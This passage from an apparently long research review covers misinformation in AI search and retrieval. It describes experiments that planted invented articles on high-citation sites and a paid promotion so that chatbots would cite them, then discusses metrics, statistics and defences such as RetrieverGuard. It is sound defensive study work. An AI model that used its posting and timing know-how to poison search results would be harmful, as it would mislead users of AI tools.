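The second topic was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, with an invented statistic as the marker. Only three tools cited those articles, and a marker appeared in 3 of the 85 answers counted from the first citation onward. The web already had plenty of material on the question, so a new article probably had less influence.

That explanation fits the third topic, an invented ergonomic keyboard, less well. It had no existing pages either, yet only three tools cited it and a marker appeared in 4 of 85 answers. The questions about it included comparisons and buying decisions, which a tool could answer from pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues note that the three topics differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the reason.

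A follow-up shows that the method can also work for other invented subjects. The team created ten more, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, and posted one article on each at Sohu, YouTube and the programming site CSDN. Nine of the ten got at least one citation within a week, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers cited a planted article. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread. These three sites had worked best in the first experiment, so the follow-up measures what a publisher can achieve once it knows where to post.

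### Limiting the harm

Liu and colleagues chose subjects on which false claims were unlikely to harm anyone who believed them. They excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, and invented institutions instead of naming real ones. They deleted their articles within four weeks of each phase, added disclaimers to those they could still edit, and then queried the tools again. They also reported their findings to all ten companies.

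In a 15-day run with the original 27 articles, the team deleted all of them after day 11, but Doubao was still citing the made-up concept on day 15.

These precautions also limit what the experiment can show. A company may well apply stricter filters to questions about medicines or elections than to questions about fuel tanks, so the test can't show how easily a false health page would get through. A test that could would be hard to justify ethically.

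### Indexing, authority and freshness

A search engine on the live web has to find a false page before it can rank it, whereas a fixed corpus contains every false document from the start. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They chose 56 data voids, which are search terms or questions for which little or no reliable content exists, and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone.

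The chatbots listed the planted page as a source or used its content in 31% of the answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established domains or on new domains that the team had submitted to search engines by hand. The remaining pages were on new domains that the team left for search engines to find. The two percentages are consistent only if none of these pages appeared in an answer. Most likely the search engines had not found them. If so, their results don't show how well the chatbots resist false pages.

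Live tests also measure the effect of a site's standing. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five remote travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker every time. The other sites needed at least 20 articles to get noticed, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. Ownership may matter too, since 25.9% of Doubao's citations were to sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance, 13.5 times those sites' share of citations from other tools.

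Live tests can also measure how quickly new misinformation reaches a chatbot's answers, which tests on a fixed corpus cannot. Doubao cited the made-up concept on the first day and ChatGPT on the fourth. In a separate trial, Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research technique. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and Doubao cited one of them within the following hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

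A live test also includes any warnings and filters the company has added. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page also flagged it. Skeptical questions led to slightly more warnings and slightly fewer successes for the planted pages, but the sample was too small to measure these differences well.

### What an outside tester cannot see

A live test cannot measure what share of the relevant pages in a search index are false, because nobody outside the company knows how many relevant pages the index holds. NewsGuard reports that the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, but it is unknown how many of them any search engine indexed. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and others that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked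 sites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than the volume of articles.

Testers can vary how many false pages they add. Liu and colleagues posted between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of their invented subjects. The subject with one article received 24 citations, and the subject with 20 received 128. This increase does not show how many more answers were affected, because the subjects differed and one answer can cite several articles.

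The full ranking is also hidden. A citation shows that a page was selected, but a missing citation could mean that the page ranked just below the cutoff or that the tool never retrieved it. The cutoff also varies between tools. In the mapping exercise, Grok averaged 52 citations per question and Qwen averaged 6.5. A planted article therefore had many more chances to be cited in Grok's answers, which may partly explain Grok's high citation rate.

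Testers also cannot tell which component failed. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Retrieval may have returned a page that repeated the false attribution, or the model may have misread a page that debunked it. Abu-Fadel also cites a study of Google's AI summaries, which found that the linked pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims. Better retrieval alone might not fix such errors. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, replaced live web search with a fixed corpus partly because live search makes it hard to isolate the retriever.

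Repeating a live test later will probably produce a different result. NewsGuard warns that its audits will give different results weeks or months later, as corrections appear and companies update their systems. Location, subscription level and earlier conversations can also change the answers. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), whose benchmark depends on a commercial search service, reports that the same query can return different pages in a different order on different days. It recommends testing all systems within a short period and saving the raw search results. Saved results let others check how a model used the evidence, but only for the searches made at the time.

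### An invented concept has no correct pages

No page about the Cactus Gravity Protocol existed until Liu and colleagues published their articles, and every page about it afterwards was false. A retrieval model that returned one of these pages could not have ranked it above a correct one, and nDCG would be undefined because no document was relevant. The right response was to say that no reliable source supports the concept, so the experiment mostly tests the answering model and the product's filters.

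A disputed fact is different because correct pages compete with false ones for the same places, and earlier tests found that adding more correct pages reduces false answers. Many of the stories in the NPR test had been public for months and had attracted corrections, so its 7% failure rate is consistent with the made-up concept's success in eight of ten tools. A new rumour falls between these two cases because it starts with no corrections but may gain some within hours or days. For this reason, NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and its results may be a better guide to that early period than either experiment.

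## How the false share and the metric change the result

Researchers using a fixed corpus can set its share of false documents, which nobody outside a search company can do for that company's index. The same retrieval model may look robust or fragile depending on where the researchers put the false documents and how they score the ranking.

### One ranking under several metrics

Suppose a search returns these five pages, and the two correct ones are the only relevant pages in the corpus:

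1. A false page written by an AI
2. A correct page written by a person
3. A correct page written by an AI
4. An irrelevant page written by a person
5. A false page written by a person

For nDCG@5, the correct pages contribute 0.631 and 0.5, a total of 1.131. The best possible order would give 1 + 0.631, or 1.631, so the score is 1.131 / 1.631, or 0.693. Two of the top five pages are false, so the false share is 40%. The first false page outranks both correct pages and the second outranks neither, so the mean help-defeat rate is 50%.

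Huang and colleagues use the NDSR difference to compare how much of the top k comes from each source, so it depends only on authorship. The human pages at ranks 2, 4 and 5 have a combined weight of 1.45 and the AI pages have 1.50, out of a total of 2.95, so the difference is about −0.02. Compatibility, the health track's measure, gives a helpful score of 0.325 and a harmful score of 0.456 if we set p = 0.8 and treat the two correct pages as equally good and the two false pages as equally bad.

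Three changes to the ranking show what each metric responds to:

| Ranking | nDCG@5 | False share | Mean help-defeat rate | NDSR difference | Helpful / harmful compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.693 | 40% | 50% | −0.02 | 0.325 / 0.456 |
| Irrelevant pages replace both false ones | 0.693 | 0% | Undefined | −0.02 | 0.325 / 0 |
| The first two pages swap authors | 0.693 | 40% | 50% | +0.23 | 0.325 / 0.456 |
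| Both correct pages move to the top | 1.0 | 40% | 0% | +0.23 | 0.605 / 0.176 |

nDCG and the NDSR difference stay the same in the second row, even though the false pages are gone. In the third row, the NDSR difference jumps even though every claim stays where it was. The NDSR difference is therefore a good measure of source bias, but it doesn't measure misinformation.

Reordering the top five pages doesn't change the false share, so it stays at 40% even if the correct pages move to the top. The share also depends on the cutoff, and in the original ranking it is 100% for the top page, 50% for the top two and 25% for the top four.

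The help-defeat rate depends on order, but very different rankings can have the same mean. If the order were correct, false, false, correct, irrelevant, each false page would outrank one of the two correct pages, and the mean would again be 50%. The searcher would see a correct page first, though, and nDCG@5 would be 0.877. Harmful compatibility reflects both the presence and the position of false pages, but someone must first label them as false, and the metric cannot reveal source bias.

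### The truth-blind baseline

A drop in nDCG is easier to interpret next to the score of a model that is completely insensitive to the changed facts. Imagine a truth-blind model, which puts a document and its false twins next to each other in random order. Suppose a query has one relevant document, which would rank first if the corpus had no twins. With m twins, the document is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to m + 1, so its expected score is

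expected nDCG = (1 / (m + 1)) × sum over i = 1, …, m + 1 of 1 / log₂(1 + i)

This is a special case of the method in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008), which averages a metric over every possible order of the tied documents. For nDCG, this doesn't require listing the orders, because each position in a tied group gets the group's average gain, which is 1 / (m + 1) here.

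| False twins | Chance that the correct document is first | Expected nDCG@10 | Expected nDCG@3 | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 50% | 0.815 | 0.815 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.710 | 0.710 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.590 | 0.426 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.454 | 0.213 | 50% |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of original-twin pairs in which the original ranks higher. It stays at 50% throughout because the model is no worse at distinguishing the original from any one twin when there are nine twins. So nDCG can fall even when the model's ability to distinguish them has not worsened. The first twin lowers nDCG by 0.185 and the second by only 0.105, but the smaller drop does not mean that the model is adapting to false documents.

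The average also depends on how the false documents are spread across queries, even when their share of the corpus stays the same. The truth-blind model scores 0.815 if 300 queries get one twin each, but 0.910 if 60 of those queries get five twins each and the other 240 get none.

Chen and Zhang added false twins to SciFact at random. If they drew from both of their sets of twins, a truth-blind model that started at 1.0 would score about 0.964 when the twins equalled 20% of the authentic documents, 0.835 at 100% and 0.710 at 200%. These figures count only the twins of relevant documents. A model with constant discrimination would therefore show a steady decline.

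The main test gave every document exactly one twin, and the results look better against a truth-blind baseline than the raw losses suggest. Most SciFact queries have a single relevant document. A truth-blind Stella-1.5B would have scored at most 58.9, which is 81.5% of its clean nDCG@3 of 72.2. It would probably have scored lower, because a relevant document in second place also has to compete with the twin of the document above it. The measured score was 63.2, so the model must have ranked the original above its twin in at least roughly two thirds of cases.

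On HotpotQA, where each question has two relevant articles, a truth-blind model with a perfect clean ranking would fall from 100 to 65.3. Stella-1.5B started lower, at 86.9, and still scored 72.1. Its large loss on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that it discriminated worst there.

Beating the baseline doesn't prove that a model recognises false claims, because rewriting may have lowered the twins' scores for other reasons. This check also requires true twins.

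### A procedure for varying the false share

The experiments described so far suggest a way to vary the share so that the resulting curve has a clear meaning.

1. State the denominator, and also give the number of false and correct documents per query.

2. Keep the number of correct documents fixed. Adding correct documents weakened an unchanged false one in the biomedical test by Chen and colleagues. If each false passage replaces a Wikipedia passage, as in the test by Yigit-Sert, the slope combines the effect of gaining a falsehood with that of losing evidence. The number should ideally be the same for every query as well. Bigdeli and colleagues used up to ten helpful pages per topic, and on a topic with only one, a false document's help-defeat rate can only be 0% or 100%.

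3. Include zero. Jiang and colleagues report that when a language model estimates credibility, two competing defences decline substantially as the false share rises, while one version of their own stays nearly level on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. A level line is good news only if it begins near the score with no false documents. For ordinary retrieval on HotpotQA, a curve that began at one false document would have missed most of the damage.

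4. Nest the added sets, so that the documents at each level include all those from the level below. Otherwise a query might have a false competitor at 20% and lose it at 40%, which adds noise. Nesting also makes it easier to notice when something besides the number of false documents has changed, as it apparently did under BM25 in the test by Yu and colleagues. Calculating BM25's word statistics once, on the clean corpus, would remove one possible cause.

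5. Choose at random which queries get false documents. If experimenters instead pick the queries for which falsehoods are easy to find or write, the result may not hold for the rest. Random choice also leaves an untreated group in the same corpus. If its scores fall too, false documents written for one query are interfering with others.

6. Repeat the whole process with several random seeds, which should change both the choice of queries and the false documents drawn for them. Then average the results for each query before doing any statistics. Five runs on 50 queries are still a sample of 50 queries, and treating them as 250 would make the result look far more certain than it is.

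7. Report the change for each query, along with the average and a paired confidence interval.

It is also best to vary the number of affected queries separately from the number of false documents per affected query. The first measures how widespread misinformation is, and the second how heavily it targets a question.

### Paired intervals and the number of queries

A retrieval model can score 1.0 on one query and 0 on the next, and this variability can lead a comparison to the wrong conclusion. *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, by Voorhees and Buckley, uses TREC results to estimate how often this happens with a given number of topics. The experimenter can remove much of the problem by pairing scores, subtracting each query's score with false documents from its score without them, which cancels out the query's difficulty.

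If the mean of these differences over n queries is d and their standard deviation is s, the 95% confidence interval is

d ± t × s / √n

where t is about 2 for 50 queries. Suppose the truth-blind model faces one twin on each of 50 queries, and the twin wins in exactly half. Twenty-five queries lose 0.369 and the rest lose nothing. The mean loss is 0.185, with an interval from 0.132 to 0.238.

Sakai (2015), in *Topic set size design*, explains how to choose n in advance. The main input is the effect size, which is the smallest mean difference worth detecting divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the required number of queries is approximately

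n = (2.80 / effect size)² + 1.92

After a small correction, an effect size of 0.5 requires 34 queries, 0.2 requires 199, and 0.1 requires 787. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, those correspond to nDCG losses of 0.125, 0.05 and 0.025. Running the formula backwards shows what some of the existing tests could reliably detect:

| Test | Queries | Smallest detectable effect size |
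|---|---|---|
| Bigdeli and colleagues, 2020 topics | 22 | 0.63 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues, 2021 topics | 27 | 0.56 |
| SciFact | 300 | 0.16 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.09 |

Each attack produced 193 documents for the 2020 topics, but these aren't 193 independent tests, because there are only 22 topics and documents on the same topic compete with the same helpful pages. If the gap between two attacks' help-defeat rates varied across topics with a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison on 22 topics could easily miss a true average gap of less than about 19 points. The gap between free generation and paraphrasing is large enough to detect with so few topics, but small differences between the best attacks may not be.

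Small test collections are an old problem. Sakai quotes a 1975 report in which Jones and Van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 topics to be "of no real value" and 250 to be minimally acceptable. Most collections since then have had only 50 to 100 topics.

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, compared significance tests by simulating new topics for pairs of systems whose true difference they controlled and calculating more than 500 million p-values. The paired t-test and the permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, gave false alarms at almost exactly the intended rate. Bootstrap tests gave slightly too many, at 5.9% instead of 5% with 50 topics. The Wilcoxon and sign tests were unreliable and got worse as the number of topics grew.

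They also showed that experiments on a small collection usually miss a small difference between systems. With 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 in average precision, the t-test found a significant difference only 9.5% of the time. About 7% of those significant results favored the worse system.

Their simulations compared pairs of ordinary systems, whereas a misinformation test usually compares one system with itself before and after false documents are added. The score changes then have an unusual distribution, because many queries show no change and, with a dense retriever and unlabelled false documents, no query's score can rise. The Wilcoxon test is an especially bad choice here because it discards every query with a difference of zero, which removes the queries where the model's score did not fall.

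Because no query's score can rise, a statistically significant loss is almost guaranteed with enough queries. Comparing two losses is more informative. For each query, the experimenter can subtract the loss caused by a true twin from the loss caused by a false twin, counting only the original as relevant in both runs. The average difference, reported with an interval, estimates how much the false claim itself matters. The same method can compare two models on the same false documents.

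Testing many models at many false shares also makes false alarms more likely. Five models form ten pairs, and ten independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Sakai recommends a procedure designed for multiple comparisons when every pair is of interest. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem.

### Documents that nobody has judged

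Standard evaluation gives no credit for an unjudged document. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used debates between language models to look for relevant passages that were unlabeled in existing benchmarks. Such passages made up an average of 17.1% of the top ten results across 25 retrieval systems, and the rate was higher for several of the more advanced systems.

Missing labels can make a misinformation test understate or overstate the harm done by false documents. If a false document pushes down a correct but unlabelled page, nDCG does not fall. If it pushes down the only labelled page while an unlabelled correct one stays in first place, nDCG falls even though the searcher would hardly be affected. Missing labels also mean that the number of correct documents is not really fixed.

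*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes two alternatives to treating unjudged documents as irrelevant, one of which is to delete them from the ranking before scoring it. If the added false documents had no labels, deleting them would restore the clean ranking and make every model look perfectly robust. In the five-page example, nDCG@5 would rise from 0.693 to 1.0. Experimenters know which documents they added, so they should label those as false and keep them in the ranking.

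The other option is to report the range of possible scores, from the score if every unjudged document is irrelevant to the score if every one is relevant. The paper describes this for metrics based on weighted precision, but it also works for nDCG. If the fourth page in the example were unjudged instead of irrelevant, the score would be between 0.693 and 0.733. A wide range suggests that the labels cannot support a conclusion.

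Language models can fill many of the gaps in relevance judgments. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, deleted relevant documents from the judgments of three TREC datasets and had models label the unjudged documents. With only 10% of the judgments left, the results still agreed closely with those from the full set. The average Kendall correlation was 0.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.87 for the smaller Vicuna-7B. But these labels measure only relevance, and a false twin is on topic by design. A labelling model could easily mark it relevant, which would raise the retriever's score for finding it. The labels for truth have to come from another source, such as the record of what the experimenter changed.

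### Two scores instead of one

It is tempting to combine usefulness and safety in a single score, as the health track did by subtracting harmful compatibility from helpful compatibility. These 2021 results from Clarke and colleagues show what the subtraction hides:

| Run | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| mt5 | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| all_use_sup_cre | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
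| watgoog | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| BM25 baseline | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |

The first two runs have nearly the same combined score but behave very differently. The second, from the University of Geneva, merged rankings from separate models of usefulness, supportiveness and credibility. Compared with the mt5 reranker, it had 38% less harmful compatibility and 30% less helpful compatibility. The watgoog run found almost nothing of value but still beat the BM25 baseline. A system that returned only irrelevant pages would score 0, which is higher than both watgoog and BM25.

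Subtracting harmful from helpful compatibility also gives the two equal weight. If harm counted double, mt5 would score −0.111 and all_use_sup_cre −0.053, so the Geneva run would be clearly better. If harm counted half as much as help, mt5 would score higher. A single published score uses one weighting, although a hospital and a general search engine could reasonably choose different ones.

Clarke and colleagues also plot the two scores on separate axes, which avoids this. A run is clearly better than another if it is more helpful and less harmful, as all_use_sup_cre is than the BM25 baseline. The mt5 run is both more helpful and more harmful than that baseline, so whether it is an improvement depends on the use.

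A test with added false documents can use the same kind of plot, with nDCG on one axis and the share of queries where a false document outranks every correct one on the other. Each model gets one point per false share, with a confidence interval on each axis. A model that demotes too many pages would score worse only on nDCG, while one that ranks false documents above the correct ones would score worse on both. For the truth-blind model, the value on the second axis is m / (m + 1), where m is the number of twins, so it is 50% with one twin and 67% with two.

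## When test fakes resemble training fakes

A defence can do better on both axes of such a plot without learning anything about truth if the false documents in the test resemble those in its training data. The retrieval model may have learned to recognise one language model's prose or the patterns that one prompt produces, and it could then fail on falsehoods written another way. RetrieverGuard, the training method that Chen and Zhang evaluated with their false twins, shows how hard it is to tell what a model has learned.

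### How RetrieverGuard trains a retriever

The method takes an existing retriever, Stella, and trains it further on a corpus's own documents, without queries or relevance judgments. The training is contrastive, which means that the network learns to give similar embeddings to texts that belong together and dissimilar embeddings to texts that don't. It compares each authentic document with three things:

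- The same document again (the positive example). The network randomly switches off about a tenth of its internal signals on each reading, a technique called dropout, so two readings give slightly different embeddings. Training pulls them together.
- Other authentic documents in the same training batch (soft negatives). Training pushes these away.
- The document's own false twin (the hard negative), from a set called Fake1. Training pushes this away too.

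If s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, the loss that training tries to reduce is

−log [ exp(s_same / τ) / (exp(s_same / τ) + exp(s_twin / τ) + sum over other documents of exp(s_other / τ)) ]

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. Suppose τ is 0.05, two readings of a document have a similarity of 0.98, and the document and its twin have a similarity of 0.95. The loss is about 0.44. Lowering the twin's similarity to 0.85 cuts the loss to 0.07. Unrelated documents with similarities around 0.3 contribute almost nothing, so reducing the loss depends almost entirely on separating each document from its twin.

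The formula contains no query, so it doesn't directly teach the model which of two texts a query should match. The training helps a search only if queries end up closer to the authentic documents than to the twins. This could happen if the network finds traits common to GPT-3.5's rewrites and moves every text with those traits in the same direction. That would reduce the loss for all pairs at once without requiring any knowledge of the facts, and the queries, which people wrote, would stay near the human documents. Chen and Zhang come close to describing this when they write that the method captures "textual rules and styles of false information".

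### What the training gained

Chen and Zhang tested the trained models with Fake1 added to the corpus and then with a second set of twins, Fake2, which they call unseen. These are the changes in nDCG@3, multiplied by 100, for Stella-1.5B:

| Dataset | Gain without twins | Gain with Fake1 | Gain with Fake2 | Loss from Fake2 before training | Loss from Fake2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
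| SciFact | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.4 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| NFCorpus | −0.3 | +2.3 | +1.9 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Climate-FEVER | +1.1 | +4.4 | +5.0 | 9.5 | 5.6 |

A model that gets better at search in general will also score higher on a polluted corpus, so the gain without twins should be subtracted from the gain with them. The remaining gains, in the order of the table, are 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 points with Fake1 and 0.8, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.9 with Fake2. On SciFact, half of the apparent gain with Fake2 was unrelated to false documents. Chen and Zhang report that training reduced the decline on Climate-FEVER with Fake1 by 4.4 points, but the score rose by that amount, while the decline shrank by 3.3.

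The training removed 9% of the loss caused by Fake2 on SciFact, 13% on HotpotQA, 20% on NFCorpus and 41% on Climate-FEVER. Each score is an average of three runs, which mostly varied by less than 0.5, so the 0.8 gain on SciFact could be largely noise. The other gains are probably real.

The model also did more than memorise the individual twins in Fake1, since most of the benefit carried over to Fake2 on every dataset except SciFact. On SciFact, the gain after subtracting the change without twins fell from 1.7 on Fake1 to 0.8 on Fake2 for the larger model, and from 2.6 to 1.4 for the smaller one. On the other three datasets, the smaller model did slightly better on Fake2 than on Fake1.

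### What Fake2 shares with Fake1

Fake2 is unseen only in that its exact texts are new. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote Fake2 and the training fakes by the same method and from the same originals, so they cover the same topics. The originals were also in the training data. In training and in both tests, humans wrote every true document and AI wrote every false one.

Style alone could therefore explain the gains. The stylistic signal in such lightly edited twins may be faint, but the gains are small enough that a faint signal could produce them.

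The choice of training settings may also have helped a little. Chen and Zhang chose the dropout rate by comparing scores. They don't report which set they used, but they describe Fake2 as a "validation expansion". The dropout rates they tried gave SciFact scores between 64.8 and 65.3, so this choice could have added at most half a point.

They also report that the trained model keeps its advantage as the number of twins rises to 200% of the authentic documents. If those twins came from Fake1 and Fake2, half of the twins at the 200% level were the exact texts the model had learned to rank lower.

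Chen and Zhang concede that the method could overfit to specific types of deceptive text on larger and more diverse datasets. Their result still supports the narrower claim that a retriever can learn to rank one generator's false rewrites lower, with little or no loss in retrieval performance on the clean corpus, and that this extends to new rewrites from the same generator. This could help a search company that has discovered a disinformation campaign and can collect or imitate its articles.

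### How much a detector can depend on style

Misinformation detectors, which label a text as true or false, show how badly a model can fail when it relies on style. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, had Llama 3 rewrite true and false items in contrasting styles. In training, one style always went with true items and the other with false ones, and in the test the pairing was the reverse. These are the average accuracies over 16 datasets for a detector built on DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT:

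| What distinguished the two styles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training and test) | 80.2% |
| General AI rewriting | 11.2% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 19.2% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% |
| A young or an elderly author | 74.6% |

An accuracy far below 50% means the detector relied on style and made little use of content. The last row serves as a control because Llama 3 was bad at imitating authors of different ages, and human annotators could hardly tell which age group it was imitating. With almost no style to learn, the detector lost less than six points of accuracy.

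Completely reversing the pairing of style and truth is a harsh test, and few real datasets link the two so closely. But in both RetrieverGuard's training data and its test data, every AI-written document is false.

Wan and colleagues also tried to remove the styles by having a language model summarise every text before training and testing. This raised accuracy after general AI rewriting from 11.2% to 36.2%, still worse than guessing. In another experiment, they used fixed rules to turn questions into statements containing either the right answer or a wrong one, so that true and false statements had the same style. The detectors did only slightly better than chance on these statements.

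Detectors can treat AI authorship as a sign of falsehood. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which detectors flagged AI-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, and labelled true news as fake after a language model paraphrased it.

Fakes from a new generator can still resemble the training fakes. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) tested a detector on articles from GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Llama 2, because most existing datasets came from GPT-3.5. The detector was 2.0 to 4.0 points more accurate than the next best. The paper attributes this to features that distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, and many generators may share those features. The result is therefore good evidence that the detector transfers between generators, but not that it recognises falsehood.

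In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested systems that check whether a news photograph belongs with its caption, using AI-altered versions of both real and fake pairs. When an image model redrew the photographs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 64.4%. It still caught 93.1% of the fake pairs, but it recognised only 35.7% of the real ones, down from 75.6%. A test that altered only the fakes would not have shown this drop. The system may not have been reacting to AI style, however, because a redrawn photograph is also harder to match with its original source on the web.

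Test fakes can also differ too much from training fakes. *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) found that detectors systematically misclassified AI-written headlines, and suggested that training on human writing may not prepare them for AI text.

### Whether retrieval defences transfer

Detectors judge a text by itself, while retrievers compare it with a query, so detector failures don't prove that retrievers will also fail. There is less evidence on retrieval defences, and it is mixed.

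Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, a defence unrelated to the Reddit benchmark of the same name, trained a small dense retriever to rank a correct passage above an AI rewrite of it. Unlike RetrieverGuard, the training used real queries. The rewrites added invented facts, flipped key facts or introduced bad reasoning, and the test fakes were of the same three types. An attack succeeded if a false passage outranked the correct one and misled the answering model. The counts below follow from the success rates that Kumar and colleagues report for questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches:

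| False share | Queries for which the search found a false passage | Successful attacks, ordinary training | Successful attacks, training on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise the 10% condition, where the defence reduced the success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, a difference of two queries. At the other three levels, the retriever trained on fakes did worse, although these differences are also small enough to be chance. The test even seems to reuse training questions, because the dataset has 1,000 questions and the retrieval scores cover all of them. A close match between training and test fakes therefore does not guarantee a good result.

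The training made the retriever better at search. With 10% false passages, it found the correct passage in the top five for 31.9% of questions, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary version. This improvement does not by itself show that the defence worked.

On medical documents from NFCorpus, the attack success rate was 0.7% with the defence and 0.8% without it. Both retrievers found the right document in their top five only about 2% of the time, so this is a weak test of whether the defence works on new domains, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it does.

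In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed the queries instead of the documents. For example, one altered query about who runs Apple contains the false premise that Steve Jobs still does. Qwen3-32B wrote the altered queries for training and GPT-4o wrote those for the test, so the test queries came from a generator not used in training. But both sets started from questions in the same dataset, Natural Questions, and both models followed the same instructions for altering them.

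For training, a language model tried to answer several altered versions of each question using one document at a time. A reranker then learned to predict how often each document would lead to the correct answer. Liu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reranker and with one trained on the same kind of altered queries, but with a simpler method that judged each document separately:

| Reranker | Original questions | Altered questions | TruthfulQA |
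|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MS MARCO | 46.1% | 40.9% | 35.5% |
| Trained on altered queries, simpler method | 54.3% | 48.0% | 45.8% |
| Full method | 53.9% | 52.6% | 47.0% |

With the same answering model, the full method raised the share of correct answers over the ordinary reranker by 11.7 points on the altered questions and 7.8 points on the originals, which leaves 3.9 points for resistance to the alterations. The simpler method gained more on the original questions than on the altered ones, so seeing altered queries in training was not enough to make a reranker resistant to them.

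The benefit over the simpler method was also smaller on different material, falling from 4.6 points on the altered questions to 1.2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Liu and colleagues also held out one type of alteration at a time, keeping the amount of training data constant. Leaving false premises out of training lowered accuracy on questions containing them from 50.2% to 45.4%. Leaving out confirmation bias, in which the query assumes a wrong claim about its subject, lowered accuracy on those questions from 53.5% to 45.2%. A new type of error therefore reduced accuracy more than a new generator did. The same might be true of defences against false documents, but tests on queries alone can't establish this.

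There is also direct evidence that retrievers learn whether a human or an AI wrote their training text. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on human passages from SciFact and Natural Questions, and then on AI rewrites of the same passages. In all eight comparisons, training on the rewrites instead of the originals shifted the model's rankings towards AI text, and in seven the model favoured AI text over human text. The relevant and irrelevant examples in the rewritten training sets apparently both came from AI text, so authorship couldn't help the model distinguish them. RetrieverGuard makes authorship a much more useful training signal, because only its hard negatives are AI-written.

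### Holding out one kind of overlap at a time

Training and test fakes can overlap in at least six ways:

| Shared feature | In Fake1 and Fake2 | A test that removes the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | GPT-3.5-turbo wrote both | Use another company's model for the test fakes |
| Prompt | Same method | Write new articles that argue for a false answer |
| Source document | Same originals | Train on half the corpus and test queries about the other half |
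| Topic | Same dataset | Train on climate claims and test on medical searches |
| Type of falsehood | Same mixture | Train on changed numbers and test on reversed findings |
| Date | Same originals and queries | Use events from after the retriever's training |

An experimenter could start with a test like Fake2, in which the training and test fakes overlap in every respect, and then remove one overlap at a time. If changing only the generator reduces the defence's gain from 4 points to 1, most of that gain depended on patterns specific to the original generator.

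Removing one overlap at a time can still make a defence look too strong. The defence may recognise twins from the same generator even when the prompt changes, and twins from the same prompt even when the generator changes. Its gain could then persist when either one changes but disappear when both do. Testing every combination of six overlaps would take 64 conditions, but eight would cover the most important ones: one with all six overlaps, six with one overlap removed, and one with all of them removed.

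Evaluators also have to run every test on the untrained retriever, because a new generator may write worse fakes, and a defended model would then score higher even if its defense hadn't transferred. They can measure transfer as the defended model's gain over the untrained one, again after subtracting the gain on the clean corpus. The number of training examples should stay the same throughout, as it did when Liu and colleagues left out one type of alteration.

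Splitting SciFact by source document leaves only about 150 test queries in each half, too few to detect a small gain reliably. Training a second model with the halves swapped would let every query be used once for held-out testing.

Some of this would take little work, because Chen and Zhang tuned their training separately for each of the four datasets, and each resulting model could search the other three. Pairs such as SciFact and Climate-FEVER would test a real change of topic, whereas SciFact and NFCorpus are both largely biomedical.

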